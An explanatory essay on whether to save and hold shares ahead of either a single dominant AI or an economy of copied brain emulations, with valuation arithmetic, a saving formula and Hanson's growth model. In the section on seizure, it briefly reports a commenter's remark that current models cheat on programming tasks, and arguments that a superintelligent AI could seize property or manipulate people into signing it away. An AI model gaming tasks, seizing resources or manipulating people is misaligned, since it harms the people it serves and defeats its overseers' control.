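# Investing for a single dominant AI or for an economy of brain emulations: why the two scenarios give opposite advice on holding shares

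## The two scenarios and the advice drawn from each

People save so that they can buy things after they stop earning. If machines could do all human work, people might stop earning decades early, and they would spend their savings in an economy unlike any that has existed. Writers who take this possibility seriously give opposite advice. Some think saving for such a future is pointless and would rather spend. Others would save more than usual and buy company shares. Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about who will hold power once the machines arrive.

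In the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *The Apocalypse Bet* (2007), a reader asked whether people who expected a "singularity" around 2030 (roughly, the point at which smarter-than-human machines break the continuity of history) were saving less for retirement. Another commenter thought it depended on which singularity they expected. If a single dominant AI, or "singleton", is going to take charge of the world and give every human a pension, existing investments will become worthless and people may as well enjoy their money now. If the economist Robin Hanson is right, and software copies of human minds take over paid work, people should buy shares beforehand and hold them through the long rise in the stock market. The commenter added that someone with no idea what to expect should lean towards shares too.

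People still give both pieces of advice. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk told a podcast audience in January 2026 not to worry about saving for a retirement 10 or 20 years off. Musk expects AI to surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030, and output to grow so much that everyone has an income large enough for whatever they want. The columnist Allison Schrager replied the same month in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (Schrager, 2026). Schrager is also optimistic about AI, and has bet on it by owning an index fund, which holds a small piece of every company in a market.

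Musk and Schrager agree that AI will make the economy much richer, but they disagree about what will happen to people's claims on it. Musk's reason for not saving differs from the 2007 commenter's. He expects abundance and doesn't mention a single ruler. But someone must be able and willing to pay a universal income, so his argument still depends on who is in control.

### One agency at the top

The word "singleton" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

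The power over taxation and territory is the alarming one for a saver, because an agency that holds it can decide what any title deed or share certificate is worth. The power to prevent threats means nobody can overturn that decision. When a state today ruins its economy or seizes property, some of its people can leave, other states can intervene, and a better-run neighbour may overtake it. Bostrom points out that none of these protections would work against a bad singleton, because there would be nowhere else to go and no independent state to intervene or overtake it.

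Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers much more than a machine dictator. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a human dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine, if nothing else could threaten it. Bostrom even counts a moral code that everybody follows and enforces. A singleton could contain many different independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might do so little beyond guaranteeing security that its inhabitants hardly noticed it. A stock exchange could run under such a regime much as it does now.

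Whether a singleton would make investments worthless depends on what it chooses to do, and Bostrom's definition covers only what it is able to do. The commenter assumed a singleton that pensions everybody off. The effect on investors also depends on when the singleton forms. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one, but that could take centuries, and a singleton that forms in 2400 has no bearing on anyone's pension today.

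### Many agents, and copied workers

The alternative is a multipolar scenario, which LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Many agents, firms or states keep separate power and trade or compete with one another. The present world fits that description, so economists can apply what they know about markets, which is part of why they find the scenario easier to reason about.

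Hanson's version is a multipolar scenario built around the em, short for brain emulation. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) uses the older word "upload". To make an em, researchers first learn how each small part of a brain, such as a cell or a junction between cells, changes state in response to the signals it gets. They then record every part and connection of one particular brain and run the whole model on a computer. If the model of each part is good enough, the computer responds as that person would. Hanson compares this to moving a program to a new type of machine, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works. Some people doubt that an em would feel anything, but this makes little difference to the labour market, because an em lawyer who drafts contracts as well as the original lawyer competes for the same fees.

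Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* says ems might become powerful because they could think faster than biological humans on faster hardware, and because it might be possible to copy them repeatedly. Copying has the larger effect on wages. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines training one em for a job and then making a million copies. He expects cheap ems to displace humans in most jobs, perhaps within a century. In this scenario, wages fall steeply while total wealth grows, in an economy that may double in size every few weeks.

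Hanson's own advice to savers differs a little from the version in the 2007 comment, which turned it into a recommendation to profit from a boom. The 1994 essay recommends spreading one's assets, naming mutual funds and real estate, so that a large drop in wages does less damage. It also suggests looking for ways to exchange a fraction of one's future wages for other kinds of wealth, and saving more if none of this is possible. The aim is to insure against losing one's income, and the essay recommends shares only as part of a mutual fund.

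According to a footnote in the same essay, the strategy is also the right one if AI arrives before ems do. That makes the advice much more widely applicable, as machine intelligence has so far come from AI rather than scanned brains. The advice depends on machines replacing human labour while many separate owners keep their property, and emulation is one way that could happen.

### Shares and wages as assets

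A share is a tradable claim on part of a firm's future profits. Its owner receives dividends, the part of the profits that the firm pays out, or sells the share to somebody who wants the later dividends. A simple way to write what it is worth today is

V = q₁D₁/(1+r) + q₂D₂/(1+r)² + q₃D₃/(1+r)³ + …

where D₁ is next year's dividend, D₂ the dividend of the year after, and so on. Each q is the probability that the owner really receives that year's dividend and can buy something with it, and r is the yearly return that investors demand for waiting and for ordinary business risk.

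In normal times people forget about q, because it is close to 1. It stays close to 1 only while courts or some other power enforce the owner's claim and there are goods for sale that the owner does not already get for free. The forum post *Keeping capital is the challenge* adds that capital will keep its value only if reliable information remains available. An investor who cannot find out what a firm owns or earns has little control over it.

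The two scenarios change different terms in the formula. Suppose a share pays 4 a year for ever and r is 5 per cent, so the share is worth 80. If a singleton takes over after 15 years and voids all claims, every later q is zero and the share is worth about 42. If instead human-level machines arrive after 15 years, owners keep their claims, and dividends jump to 40 a year, the share is worth about 426 with r unchanged. (r would probably not stay the same in an economy growing that fast, and a higher r would lower the figure.) The takeover removes only about half of the share's value because the early dividends still arrive. But a person saving for retirement wants the money after year 15, when the share would be worthless.

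For most people, though, the largest asset is the ability to work. Suppose a 30-year-old earns 50,000 a year, expects to work for 35 more years, and has 40,000 in shares. Discounted at 3 per cent a year, the future wages are worth about 1.07 million today, about 27 times the shares. If wages fall by nine-tenths after ten years, this person loses about 583,000 in present value. To make up for that, the shares would have to be worth more than fifteen times what they are now. Hanson advises diversifying because ordinary workers have nearly all their wealth in their ability to work, which would lose most of its value if copied labour became cheap.

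National figures show the same imbalance. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell puts the capital share, the part of income that goes to owners as a return on investment, at between 20 and 40 per cent historically in the developed world, with wages making up the rest. Ownership is also very uneven. About 25 per cent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in 2022 some 42 per cent held no stocks. These people may not have the money to follow advice to buy shares before the machines come. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55 per cent of American adults had three months of expenses set aside. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) warn that people with little in savings when AI takes over their jobs could be unable to support themselves unless somebody redistributes the gains.

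### Four questions

The advice in each scenario follows from the answers to four questions. The table gives the answers that the 2007 commenter and Hanson need for their conclusions. In the table, a subsistence wage is pay that just covers the cost of keeping a worker, human or em, running.

| Question | A singleton that pensions everyone off | A multipolar economy of ems |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls resources? | One agency without rivals | Many owners: people, firms, states and ems |
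| What happens to wages? | They stop mattering, because a pension replaces them | They fall towards the subsistence wage |
| What happens to profits? | They go wherever the singleton directs them | They grow fast and reach whoever owns capital |
| Do those in power honour existing ownership? | No, or the pension makes it irrelevant | Yes, much as they do now |

Any of these eight cells could be wrong, and the sections that follow test them.

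The wage and profit rows have the most theory behind them. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, in every canonical model of automation and growth, the labour share (the part of total income that workers receive) falls towards zero once automation is advanced enough. If machines can do everything people can and far outnumber them, most of the income goes to the machines' owners. Hanson makes the stronger claim that wages fall to subsistence, which a falling labour share alone doesn't imply. If output grows a hundredfold while the labour share drops from 60 per cent to 6, workers as a group still earn ten times as much as before. Wages sink to subsistence only if the supply of workers grows faster than the demand for them, as it does in Hanson's scenario because emulations are cheap to copy.

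The models' result also depends little on how many powers there are. Human labour would be just as redundant under a singleton that used machines for all production as under competing firms that did the same. The two columns therefore differ mainly in the rows on control and ownership, and there is little evidence on ownership. AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects* notes that in a simple model humans who own capital might become very wealthy during the transition, but lists as an open problem whether they could keep that wealth. Fast-running minds might live through the equivalent of aeons during one human investor's life, and few property claims have lasted even a thousand years. The list suggests studying past expropriations to help answer the question.

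The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* rejects the idea that money will stop mattering, but its main argument is that AI which replaces labour weakens society's incentives to care about people, while existing powers become more effective and more entrenched. Small shareholders and people counting on a pension both have reason to worry about that. Trammell and Ho describe a similar objection to a universal basic income, that it depends on the state continuing to support citizens whose work has lost its value. They think the objection may be too fatalistic, since nearly every developed country already supports large numbers of elderly and disabled people who do little paid work.

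Finally, the singleton column contains two assumptions that need not go together: that old claims lapse and that everyone gets a pension. If the singleton voids old claims and pays no pension, savers and spenders are equally destitute, though the spenders at least had the use of their money. If it honours property but pays no pension, people have only their savings to live on, and those who took the advice to spend have none.

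## How a single dominant power could make private wealth worthless

How a shareholder fares under a singleton depends on how the singleton uses its power, and there are five main possibilities. It might kill everyone, let people live but seize everything they own, or provide for everybody so fully that extra money adds nothing. It might also keep property law and markets, or belong to one firm and honour the claims of that firm's shareholders.

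This example again uses a share that pays 4 a year for ever and is worth 80 at a discount rate of 5 per cent. In this case, a singleton takes power after 15 years, and the dividends arrive as usual until then.

| What the singleton does | Dividends after year 15 | Value of the share today |
|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone | Nobody is alive to spend them | 42 |
| Seizes everything | The singleton keeps them | 42 |
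| Provides for everyone in full | They buy nothing the owner lacks | 42 |
| Keeps property law and markets | They arrive and buy things | 80, or more if profits grow |
| Belongs to one firm and honours its shareholders | That firm's dividends soar; other firms' may stop | Far above 80 for that firm, perhaps 42 for others |

The figure of 42 is the value of the first 15 dividends. If the singleton kills the owner, seizes their wealth or meets all their needs, later dividends are worthless to them, as is any money saved for after year 15. If it keeps property law, or honours the claims of shareholders in the firm that owns it, saving can still be worthwhile.

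### When savings stop being useful

The blog post *Investing for the Singularity* sets aside extinction, because investment returns are irrelevant if everyone is dead. It also sets aside a benevolent AI that shares its surplus with all humanity. It discusses only a future in which property and markets survive, and all its suggestions about what to buy depend on that future.

The forum post *On Owning Galaxies* argues that owners should expect their wealth to be seized. It rejects the idea that shares in AI companies will one day trade for moons and galaxies. Property rights, it argues, are entries in government databases that hold only while somebody powerful enforces them. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they had better weapons, and an AI far stronger than any state could do the same to every human owner. Even an AI that nominally respected contracts could persuade people to sign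 everything away. *Dos Capital* quotes a similar complaint from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares asserting ownership against a superintelligence to waving a crayoned index card at the sea.

These arguments show that a superintelligence could take everything, but give less reason to think it would want to. In a comment on *On Owning Galaxies*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that nobody keeps anything if the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. But he thinks an aligned AI would probably follow its developer's written specification, much as current models are supposed to, and such specifications require the AI to serve users and obey national law. He adds that the people in charge of companies and governments are mostly rich and want to keep the present order, and that nobody would have much time to replace it. Another commenter objected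 that current models cheat on programming tasks, so they have not really absorbed their specifications. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely developers are to succeed in controlling the AI, and a saver who expects them to fail should expect to lose everything.

Governments can also take part of people's wealth without a single dominant power. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-off 50 per cent tax on AI labs. Investors who lost half of an investment would be worse off, but they could still spend the rest.

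The 2007 commenter imagined a singleton that pensions everybody off and provides for all their needs, so investments become worthless because nobody needs them. The commenter wrote that someone who had bought shares beforehand would be "not that badly off", which would be an odd thing to write about a singleton that killed or robbed people.

The pension would have to be extremely generous, though, to make private savings nearly worthless. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. Suppose a retired person has 20,000 a year from investments. If the pension is also 20,000, the investments double what the person can spend. If the pension is 200,000, they add 10 per cent, and the gain in satisfaction is about a seventh as large. With a pension of 2 million, it is about a seventieth as large. The savings would become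 completely useless only if the person already had everything that money can buy.

Very fast growth would make generous pensions cheap, even without a singleton. In *Open Thread 415*, Alexander considers an economy that grows a hundredfold. Somebody with $25,000 in the stock market would then have $2.5 million, if shares kept pace. Somebody with nothing could stay as well off as today if charity and government together redistributed 1 per cent of all wealth, because that 1 per cent would equal all the wealth that exists now. Americans already redistribute about 2 per cent of income through charity and 25 per cent through government. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* has an example that requires more growth: if American billionaires' wealth grew roughly 70,000-fold, they could give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000 from 1 per cent of it.

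But people who were as well off as today, or had $500,000, would still have plenty left to buy. *Investing for the Singularity* points out that land and historical artefacts would still be scarce. The forum post *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* suggests that wealth could also buy years of life. People soon tire of extra floor space, but if energy and computing power can prolong a mind's existence, the owner of a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one. Alexander, however, thinks that going from a six-figure to an eight-figure fortune before the singularity would mostly bring pride, such as pride in having a bigger moon than one's neighbour.

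A singleton could also make money useless by forbidding certain sales. *Contra AI 2040* proposes something close to this, with everyone receiving a share of space resources that they could not sell or pledge as collateral. If a singleton gave out land and computing power on those terms, a rich person might have no way to buy more of either.

### A singleton that leaves owners alone

Several of the singletons Bostrom allows for would have reason to keep property. In a democratic world republic, many voters would own homes and pensions and want to keep them. Independent agents with different aims would need rules about who may use what, and property law is the familiar solution. A machine that works in the background and only guarantees security may leave commercial law to those who already administer it.

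Owners might even be safer under some singletons. Bostrom argues that a good singleton could prevent arms races, and that a singleton might be stable for ever once formed. Suppose investors currently face a 1 per cent chance each year of losing their claims in a war or revolution. The share that would be worth 80 without this risk is then worth 66, so a singleton that removed the risk and respected property rights would raise the share's value by about a fifth. But it might change its policy later, when no other power could oppose it. It could also tax owners heavily without abolishing private ownership.

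Two detailed scenarios describe wealth surviving into an age of superintelligence. One is an ending of *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped to write, where a small Oversight Committee of government and business leaders takes charge. Alexander thinks wealth continues to exist in that ending because some of the existing elite are still running things. A reader instead saw a new ruling class replacing the shareholders, much as barbarian lords replaced Roman patricians. The scenario's text can't settle which reading is more realistic, but the reader makes a good point that rulers may keep money in use and still change who has it.

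The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a course in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence until 2040. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* says that the epilogue of *AI 2040* gives people permanent claims on resources in space, which they can trade for assets on Earth, so people who were already rich end up with much more of the cosmos. In that world, spending one's savings early would be a very expensive mistake. Whoever enforces permanent claims to galaxies would need something like a singleton's power, but would use it to protect owners.

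### A singleton with shareholders

A firm that built the dominant AI could become the singleton, or own it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, discussed this possibility in 2020. In a remark that Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes, Altman said that OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that one group of investors should not have all of it. (The light cone is everything that a signal sent from here could ever reach.)

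OpenAI used to cap its investors' profits. In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that the cap made sense when there might be one dominant effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), but not in a world with many great AGI companies, and he announced a move to ordinary stock (OpenAI, 2025). If OpenAI became the single winner anyway, its shareholders would now have a legal claim to its profits without that cap.

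Whether other savers would benefit depends on what they hold. Suppose 1 per cent of an index fund is in the winning firm, whose dividends rise a hundredfold while every other company stops paying dividends. The fund's total dividends are unchanged, and it is still worth 80. If the winner's dividends rise more than a hundredfold, the fund's owners gain. If the winner is a private company the fund doesn't hold, they are back to 42. *Investing for the Singularity* considers a winner with no link to public markets relatively unlikely, because building such an AI takes so much capital. It also suggests that a government might nationalise the firm, in which case most of the value could go to citizens of the leading country.

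The people who control the AI would also have to want to pay shareholders. *On Owning Galaxies* asks whether a chief executive who had made an AI personally loyal would step down because the board had a legal right to demand it. Such an executive probably would not, and would have little need to pay dividends either. Alexander answers that nobody could easily arrange this alone. The chief executive would have to replace the staff responsible for alignment without anyone asking why, and several earlier groups of such staff at OpenAI quit and founded competitors. As another commenter noted, the argument applies less well to a whole company that decides to favour itself, though the shareholders might then be among the winners.

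### How a yearly chance changes saving

Savings are useless to a person who dies, loses everything or has everything, so all three outcomes have the same effect on the decision to save. A saver can therefore add their probabilities together to get h, the chance in any year that money stops mattering for one of these reasons. A singleton that keeps property law does not increase h.

The chance that a dividend is still useful is then 1 − h after one year, (1 − h)² after two years, and so on. Later dividends lose value as they would under a higher discount rate. With h at 10 per cent, the share that was worth 80 is worth 24 to this person.

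To see how much the person should spend, suppose they live off wealth W, which earns a return r, and have logarithmic utility, so that one more unit of spending is worth 1/c to someone who already spends c. They are impatient, and count satisfaction at ρ = 2 per cent less for each year they have to wait. A unit saved until year t grows to e^(rt), but the satisfaction it brings counts for only e^(−(ρ+h)t) as much, both because of impatience and because money may have stopped mattering by then. Under the best plan, the last unit is equally valuable now and later:

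1/c₀ = e^((r−ρ−h)t)/cₜ

Planned spending therefore changes at the rate r − ρ − h. The plan as a whole must cost exactly W. Adding up the present value of all the spending gives c₀/(ρ + h), so

c₀ = (ρ + h)W

The person spends 2 per cent of wealth a year if h is zero and 12 per cent if h is 10 per cent. On wealth of 500,000, that is 10,000 or 60,000 a year. The return r does not affect the share spent, because a higher return makes saving more rewarding but also makes the person richer, and under logarithmic utility these two effects cancel.

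A yearly chance of 10 per cent adds up to a nearly nine in ten chance that money will have stopped mattering within 20 years. If r is 5 per cent, a person who acts on this estimate runs their wealth down by 7 per cent a year and has about half of it left after ten years. There is more than a one in three chance that they will still need money then.

A person may instead give probability p to money losing its role in exactly T years, and 1 − p to it keeping that role for good. The same method then gives first-year spending of ρ/(1 − pe^(−ρT)) as a fraction of wealth. If the date is 20 years away, someone who is certain of the change should spend about 6 per cent, someone who gives it a 50 per cent chance should spend 3 per cent, and someone who gives it a 10 per cent chance should hardly change their spending. So a forecast like Musk's justifies a large change in saving only for people who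 are nearly sure of it.

The results also depend on risk aversion, σ, which measures how fast the value of an extra unit of spending falls as spending rises. With σ = 2 and a 5 per cent return, spending rises from 3.5 per cent of wealth at h = 0 to 8.5 per cent at h = 10 per cent, a smaller increase than with logarithmic utility (σ = 1).

For most workers, though, W consists mainly of future wages, which they can't easily spend in advance. The 30-year-old in the earlier example has a salary of 50,000, future wages worth about 1.07 million and 40,000 in shares. The salary is about 4.5 per cent of this total, so once h passes 2.5 per cent, the spending given by the formula exceeds the salary. The person would sell the shares and then try to borrow. The model assumes the person never dies, and allowing for death would lower the threshold further. An h much smaller than 10 per cent is therefore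 enough to stop a typical worker from saving for retirement at all. If lenders reasoned in the same way, they would want higher interest rates.

### Who expects money to stop mattering

heise online's *Investments are donations* reports that OpenAI's website warned investors they could lose everything and should think of an investment as a donation, because nobody knows what role money will play after AGI. This is an expression of uncertainty rather than a prediction, and the website also cautioned that the company might never make a profit. The warning does not seem to have deterred investors. NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* mentions it alongside a funding round, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, that valued OpenAI at $300 billion.

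Elon Musk goes much further. Fortune (2025) quotes him telling a podcast that "money disappears as a concept". In the January 2026 remarks about retirement, according to HousingWire, he said that saving would not matter if any one of the podcast's predictions came true. That condition is far too weak. One of the predictions was that humanoid robots would eventually outnumber people, and this could come true while the robots' owners charged for everything the robots made. In the run-up to SpaceX's stock market listing in June, which made Musk the world's first trillionaire, he was still arguing that money would one day be irrelevant (Rogelberg, 2026).

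Alexander recommends having savings in *Open Thread 415*, which he wrote to clarify *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026). That essay could be read as an argument against saving, because it describes only a narrow range of outcomes, between total annihilation and unlimited plenty, in which a few oligarchs own everything. But even someone who believes that money will hardly matter in 2050 could need plenty of it in 2035. People in the first industries that AI disrupts might have a very bad time before the economy has grown enough to support them, and that period could outlast their savings.

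Economists and financial planners have mostly told people to ignore Musk's advice. The Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn’t a Retirement Strategy* (2026) reports that the Wharton professor Olivia S. Mitchell called it risky and potentially damaging to people's finances. Schrager objects that AI cannot suspend the basic laws of economics. This is a good reply to the claim that everything will be free, since some things would remain scarce, but it doesn't address the risk of extinction or seizure. A Fox News commentator argues that people who keep saving will be fine either way, because they will have real assets if abundance comes and be glad of them if it doesn't. This ignores what they gave up to save. For someone with a high h that sacrifice is considerable, though running out of money in old age would usually be worse.

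There is some survey evidence that workers who worry about AI expect to save less. According to the Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026), the share of American workers afraid of losing their own job to AI rose from 5 per cent in December 2024 to just over 10 per cent a year later. Over the same period, the share who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11 to 21 per cent. In *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations about Saving*, Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026) compared otherwise similar workers and found that those who feared for their jobs were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect to save less. Economists usually predict the opposite, that people who fear losing their income will save more while they can.

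The questions were about jobs and affordability, and the answers look more like those of people short of money than of people taking Musk's advice. Among workers who could afford less than the year before, 35 per cent expected to save a smaller share of their earnings, against 11 per cent of those whose purchasing power had held up. Workers who used AI in their jobs, or expected it to make them more productive, were less likely than others to expect to save less. If people were saving less because they believed AI would bring abundance, one would expect the reverse.

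Few people seem to have stopped saving because they think money will become useless. Business Insider's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* describes a poll of newsletter readers in which about 6 per cent would leave their retirement to AI and 94 per cent would stick to their savings plans. The poll is weak evidence about the general public because it had only about 200 self-selected respondents. The belief that money will become useless is probably more common among people who work on AI risk, and one forum post is titled *No one in my org puts money in their pension*.

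Others in that community have made smaller changes. In answers to *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, one person describes still saving for retirement but spending more freely on quality of life and throwing more parties. Another argues that a Roth account, an American retirement account funded from taxed income, beats an ordinary taxable account even for someone certain that the world will end by 2030, because they can still withdraw the money. The first person's behaviour roughly fits the formula for a small h. If h is 1 per cent a year, spending rises from 2 to 3 per cent of wealth, and the rest stays invested.

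## How copied workers lower wages and raise the income from capital

In a world with many owners, money is still useful, so the case for saving depends on what people can expect to earn from work and from property. Robin Hanson first argued in 1994, using a story about a lawyer, that copied minds would lower wages and raise total wealth. He later put the argument into equations.

### A lawyer and her copies

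Hanson's lawyer is an em who drafts contracts. Raising and training a human lawyer takes about 25 years. A copy of the em remembers the whole training and can start work as soon as it has a computer to run on. If somebody pays, the number of lawyers can therefore grow as fast as factories make the hardware.

Hanson assumes that a brain emulation, or em, doesn't mind whether more copies of it exist, and agrees to be copied if the copy would find its life worth living. The copy starts with nothing and has to borrow the price of its brain and body. Suppose lawyers earn 60,000 a year. The copy spends 5,000 on electricity, space and repairs and 10,000 on its loan, and it wants another 10,000 to spend as it likes. It will take any job that pays at least 25,000, so lenders have good reason to keep financing copies until there are so many lawyers that the salary drops to that level. If a different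 em is content with 2,000 to spend as it likes, the salary drops to 17,000, and most lawyers are soon copies of that em. If the price of the hardware then halves, and the loan payments with it, the salary can drop to 12,000.

Hanson's conclusion requires only a few ems to accept these terms, as long as there are too many of them to collude on wages. Lenders would look for capable people who are happy with very little, because they are the most likely to repay. After many rounds of copying, the typical em would value life even when it was hard. So Hanson expects wages to approach subsistence, even though hardly anyone alive today would volunteer to work for so little.

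Total wealth can rise while wages fall. Suppose cheap lawyers lead clients to buy ten times as much legal work. Where one lawyer used to earn 60,000, ten now earn 17,000 each, so total pay has nearly tripled while pay per lawyer has fallen by more than two-thirds. Lenders receive 100,000 of the new total of 170,000. A human lawyer who owns nothing has to compete at 17,000, while anyone with a stake in the lending firm gets part of the 100,000.

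This is why Hanson tells people to diversify or save more, whether ems or AI come first. He thinks most people who are not ems would get richer if they owned about the same fraction of every kind of wealth, including firms that lend to ems, and if a large enough part of em wages went to repaying loans. But the law might forbid such loans, or people might neglect to diversify and then ask politicians to compensate them for their losses.

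Some things would slow the fall in wages. The first ems would lack good bodies, so Hanson expects janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. New workers also take time to learn how a workplace runs. A family of copies might limit its numbers to keep fees up, much as a software company charges far more for a copy than it costs to make. Governments could tax or ban copying, though Hanson thinks that without a world government, ems would then appear in another country. He adds that delay would make the change more sudden, since computers would be cheaper by the time the first em started work.

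Wages could end up far below what a human needs to live. Hanson's essay describes an em seven millimetres tall that thinks about 260 times as fast as a person and uses 16 watts. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, one cent of electricity would power the em for about 1,000 hours' worth of work at human speed. The computers it would need don't exist and would add to the cost, but a human could not live on anything close to that rate.

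### Why wages would follow the price of computers

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, builds the argument into a standard model of economic growth. Output Y depends on general technology A and three inputs:

Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ

M stands for ordinary computers, which make workers more productive without replacing them. K is all other capital, such as factories, roads and training. L is labour, which Hanson writes as H + U, where H is human labour and U is labour by machines that can do whatever a human worker does. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. With α at 0.25, for example, 1 per cent more labour yields about 0.25 per cent more output.

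As long as machine workers cost too much, U is zero. Investors add capital and computers, the number of humans grows slowly, and wages rise in step with output per person, roughly as they have since the industrial revolution. The change comes when a machine worker can earn its keep. An investor can then use a computer either as a tool or as a worker, and will choose whichever pays more. Money moves between the two uses until they pay the same. Economists call this arbitrage. It ties the wage to the cost of owning a computer for a year, which consists of the interest on its price and the value it loses as newer computers get cheaper:

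wage = (interest rate + yearly rate at which computer prices fall) × price of a machine worker

Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35 per cent a year. Suppose interest is 5 per cent and a machine worker costs 1 million. It would have to earn nearly 400,000 a year to cover interest and the fall in its price, so nobody would buy one to replace a person earning 50,000. After about six years, its price is about 126,000 and it has to earn only 50,000. From then on, the wage for humans who do the same work halves every two years, along with the cost of the machine. Ten years later, the wage is about 1,600.

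A rise in interest rates would at first offset some of the fall in wages. If the rate jumped from 5 to 47 per cent, a machine worker at any given price would have to earn about twice as much, and human wages would be twice as high. Two more years of falling computer prices would cancel the gain. Only an interest rate that kept rising could keep wages from falling, and Hanson assumes that the rate stabilises once growth is steady.

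In a more realistic version of the model, Hanson includes a range of jobs, and computers first take over those in which people have the smallest advantage. Each job makes the others more valuable. For instance, a firm with automated book-keeping can get more out of its sales staff. Automation can therefore raise wages for a long time before it lowers them, so two centuries of rising pay are consistent with the theory. Wages fall when workers run out of jobs in which their advantage is much larger. If the human advantage in some jobs had no upper limit, wages could keep rising.

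### From 4.3 to 45 per cent

To get a growth rate, Hanson sets α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. General technology improves by 1 per cent a year and the human population grows by 1.5 per cent. Without machine workers, the economy's steady growth rate is

(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 per cent

and output doubles every 16 years. With machine workers, labour becomes something that investors can buy at computer prices, so its exponent joins that of computers:

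(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 per cent

Output now doubles every 18 months. The top of the fraction is five times as large because the workforce used to grow as fast as human births, and workers now get cheaper as fast as computers do. The bottom is half as large because the economy can reinvest its output in workers as well as machines, and those workers produce more output to reinvest. The number of workers, human and machine together, doubles in about ten months, which is faster than output grows, so output per worker halves every two years.

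The exact figure of 45 per cent deserves little trust, because small changes to the model's settings can greatly change its results. Hanson calls his settings conservative. In a variation where technology improves with experience instead of at a fixed rate, lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. He also noted that a projection of long-run growth trends gave a median date of around 2025, with large uncertainty, for a shift to doubling every year or two. That date has passed, and the world economy still takes decades to double.

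In Hanson's model, people gain from this growth only if they keep their fraction of total capital, which includes the machine workers or the debts those workers owe. If investors have logarithmic utility and the 2 per cent impatience assumed earlier, growth of 45 per cent implies a return on capital of about 47 per cent, and an owner has to reinvest 45 of those 47 points to keep their fraction. Somebody with 100,000 who did this could spend 2,000 in the first year and about 180,000 in the year that begins a decade later. Somebody who spent the whole return would have 47,000 every year, but after ten years their fraction of the world's capital would be a ninetieth of what it was. Either of them is far better off than a worker without savings, whose wage has fallen from 50,000 to about 3,000 or less. Shares bought beforehand would give this protection only if existing firms ended up owning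 much of the new capital, which is uncertain.

### A sharp transition

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expects much faster growth than in his model. He uses a doubling time of one month, which means the economy grows about 4,000-fold in a year. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, he says that all humans would have to retire quickly, though collectively they would be rich and quickly getting richer. The era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it, and he doesn't claim to know what.

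Hanson bases the monthly figure partly on past growth. In a talk about the book, he says that the forager economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 1,000 years and the industrial economy every 15 years. Growth sped up about 250 times and then about 67 times. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. The book's estimate by this method is a week to a month. His other reason is that factories can already make machines quickly. Extra machines are of limited use today because the number of people to work with them hardly changes, and ems would remove that limit.

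This change is gradual compared with an AI that takes over the world overnight, and a market economy runs throughout, but it is abrupt by any ordinary standard. Hanson already called it a sharp transition in his 1994 essay. With the range of jobs in his growth model, machines could go from doing a quarter of all job types to three-quarters in four years. In the 2016 interview, he says the em revolution could happen within five years once it appears, and that people should have assets or insurance ready instead of waiting for clear signs. Somebody who waited until wages were falling would have to buy assets out of a shrinking income, probably at prices that had already risen. In the talk, he says people without assets, insurance or a sharing arrangement would starve.

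In a review for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan, a friendly critic, called the monthly doubling the book's craziest claim. Growth eras are a very small sample for making predictions. Caplan also quotes the book's estimate from 3D printers, some of which can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in five weeks. Caplan answers that hundreds of bottlenecks would get in the way. Zoning rules, scarce natural resources, or any crucial task that ems did badly and humans had to do at human speed might be enough on its own. He would be amazed if an em economy even doubled the world's growth rate. In a second Econlib post, he says the economy will never double in a single year.

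Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in the comments which bottleneck was so severe that no technical advance could double its capacity in a year. The question is fair for factories and power stations, but it doesn't address zoning. Another commenter asked what the ems would produce so much of. Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling and buildings. A 4,000-fold increase in output would therefore consist largely of more ems and the equipment to run them. Human owners would have claims on an enormous amount of hardware, and their standard of living would depend on what they could exchange it for.

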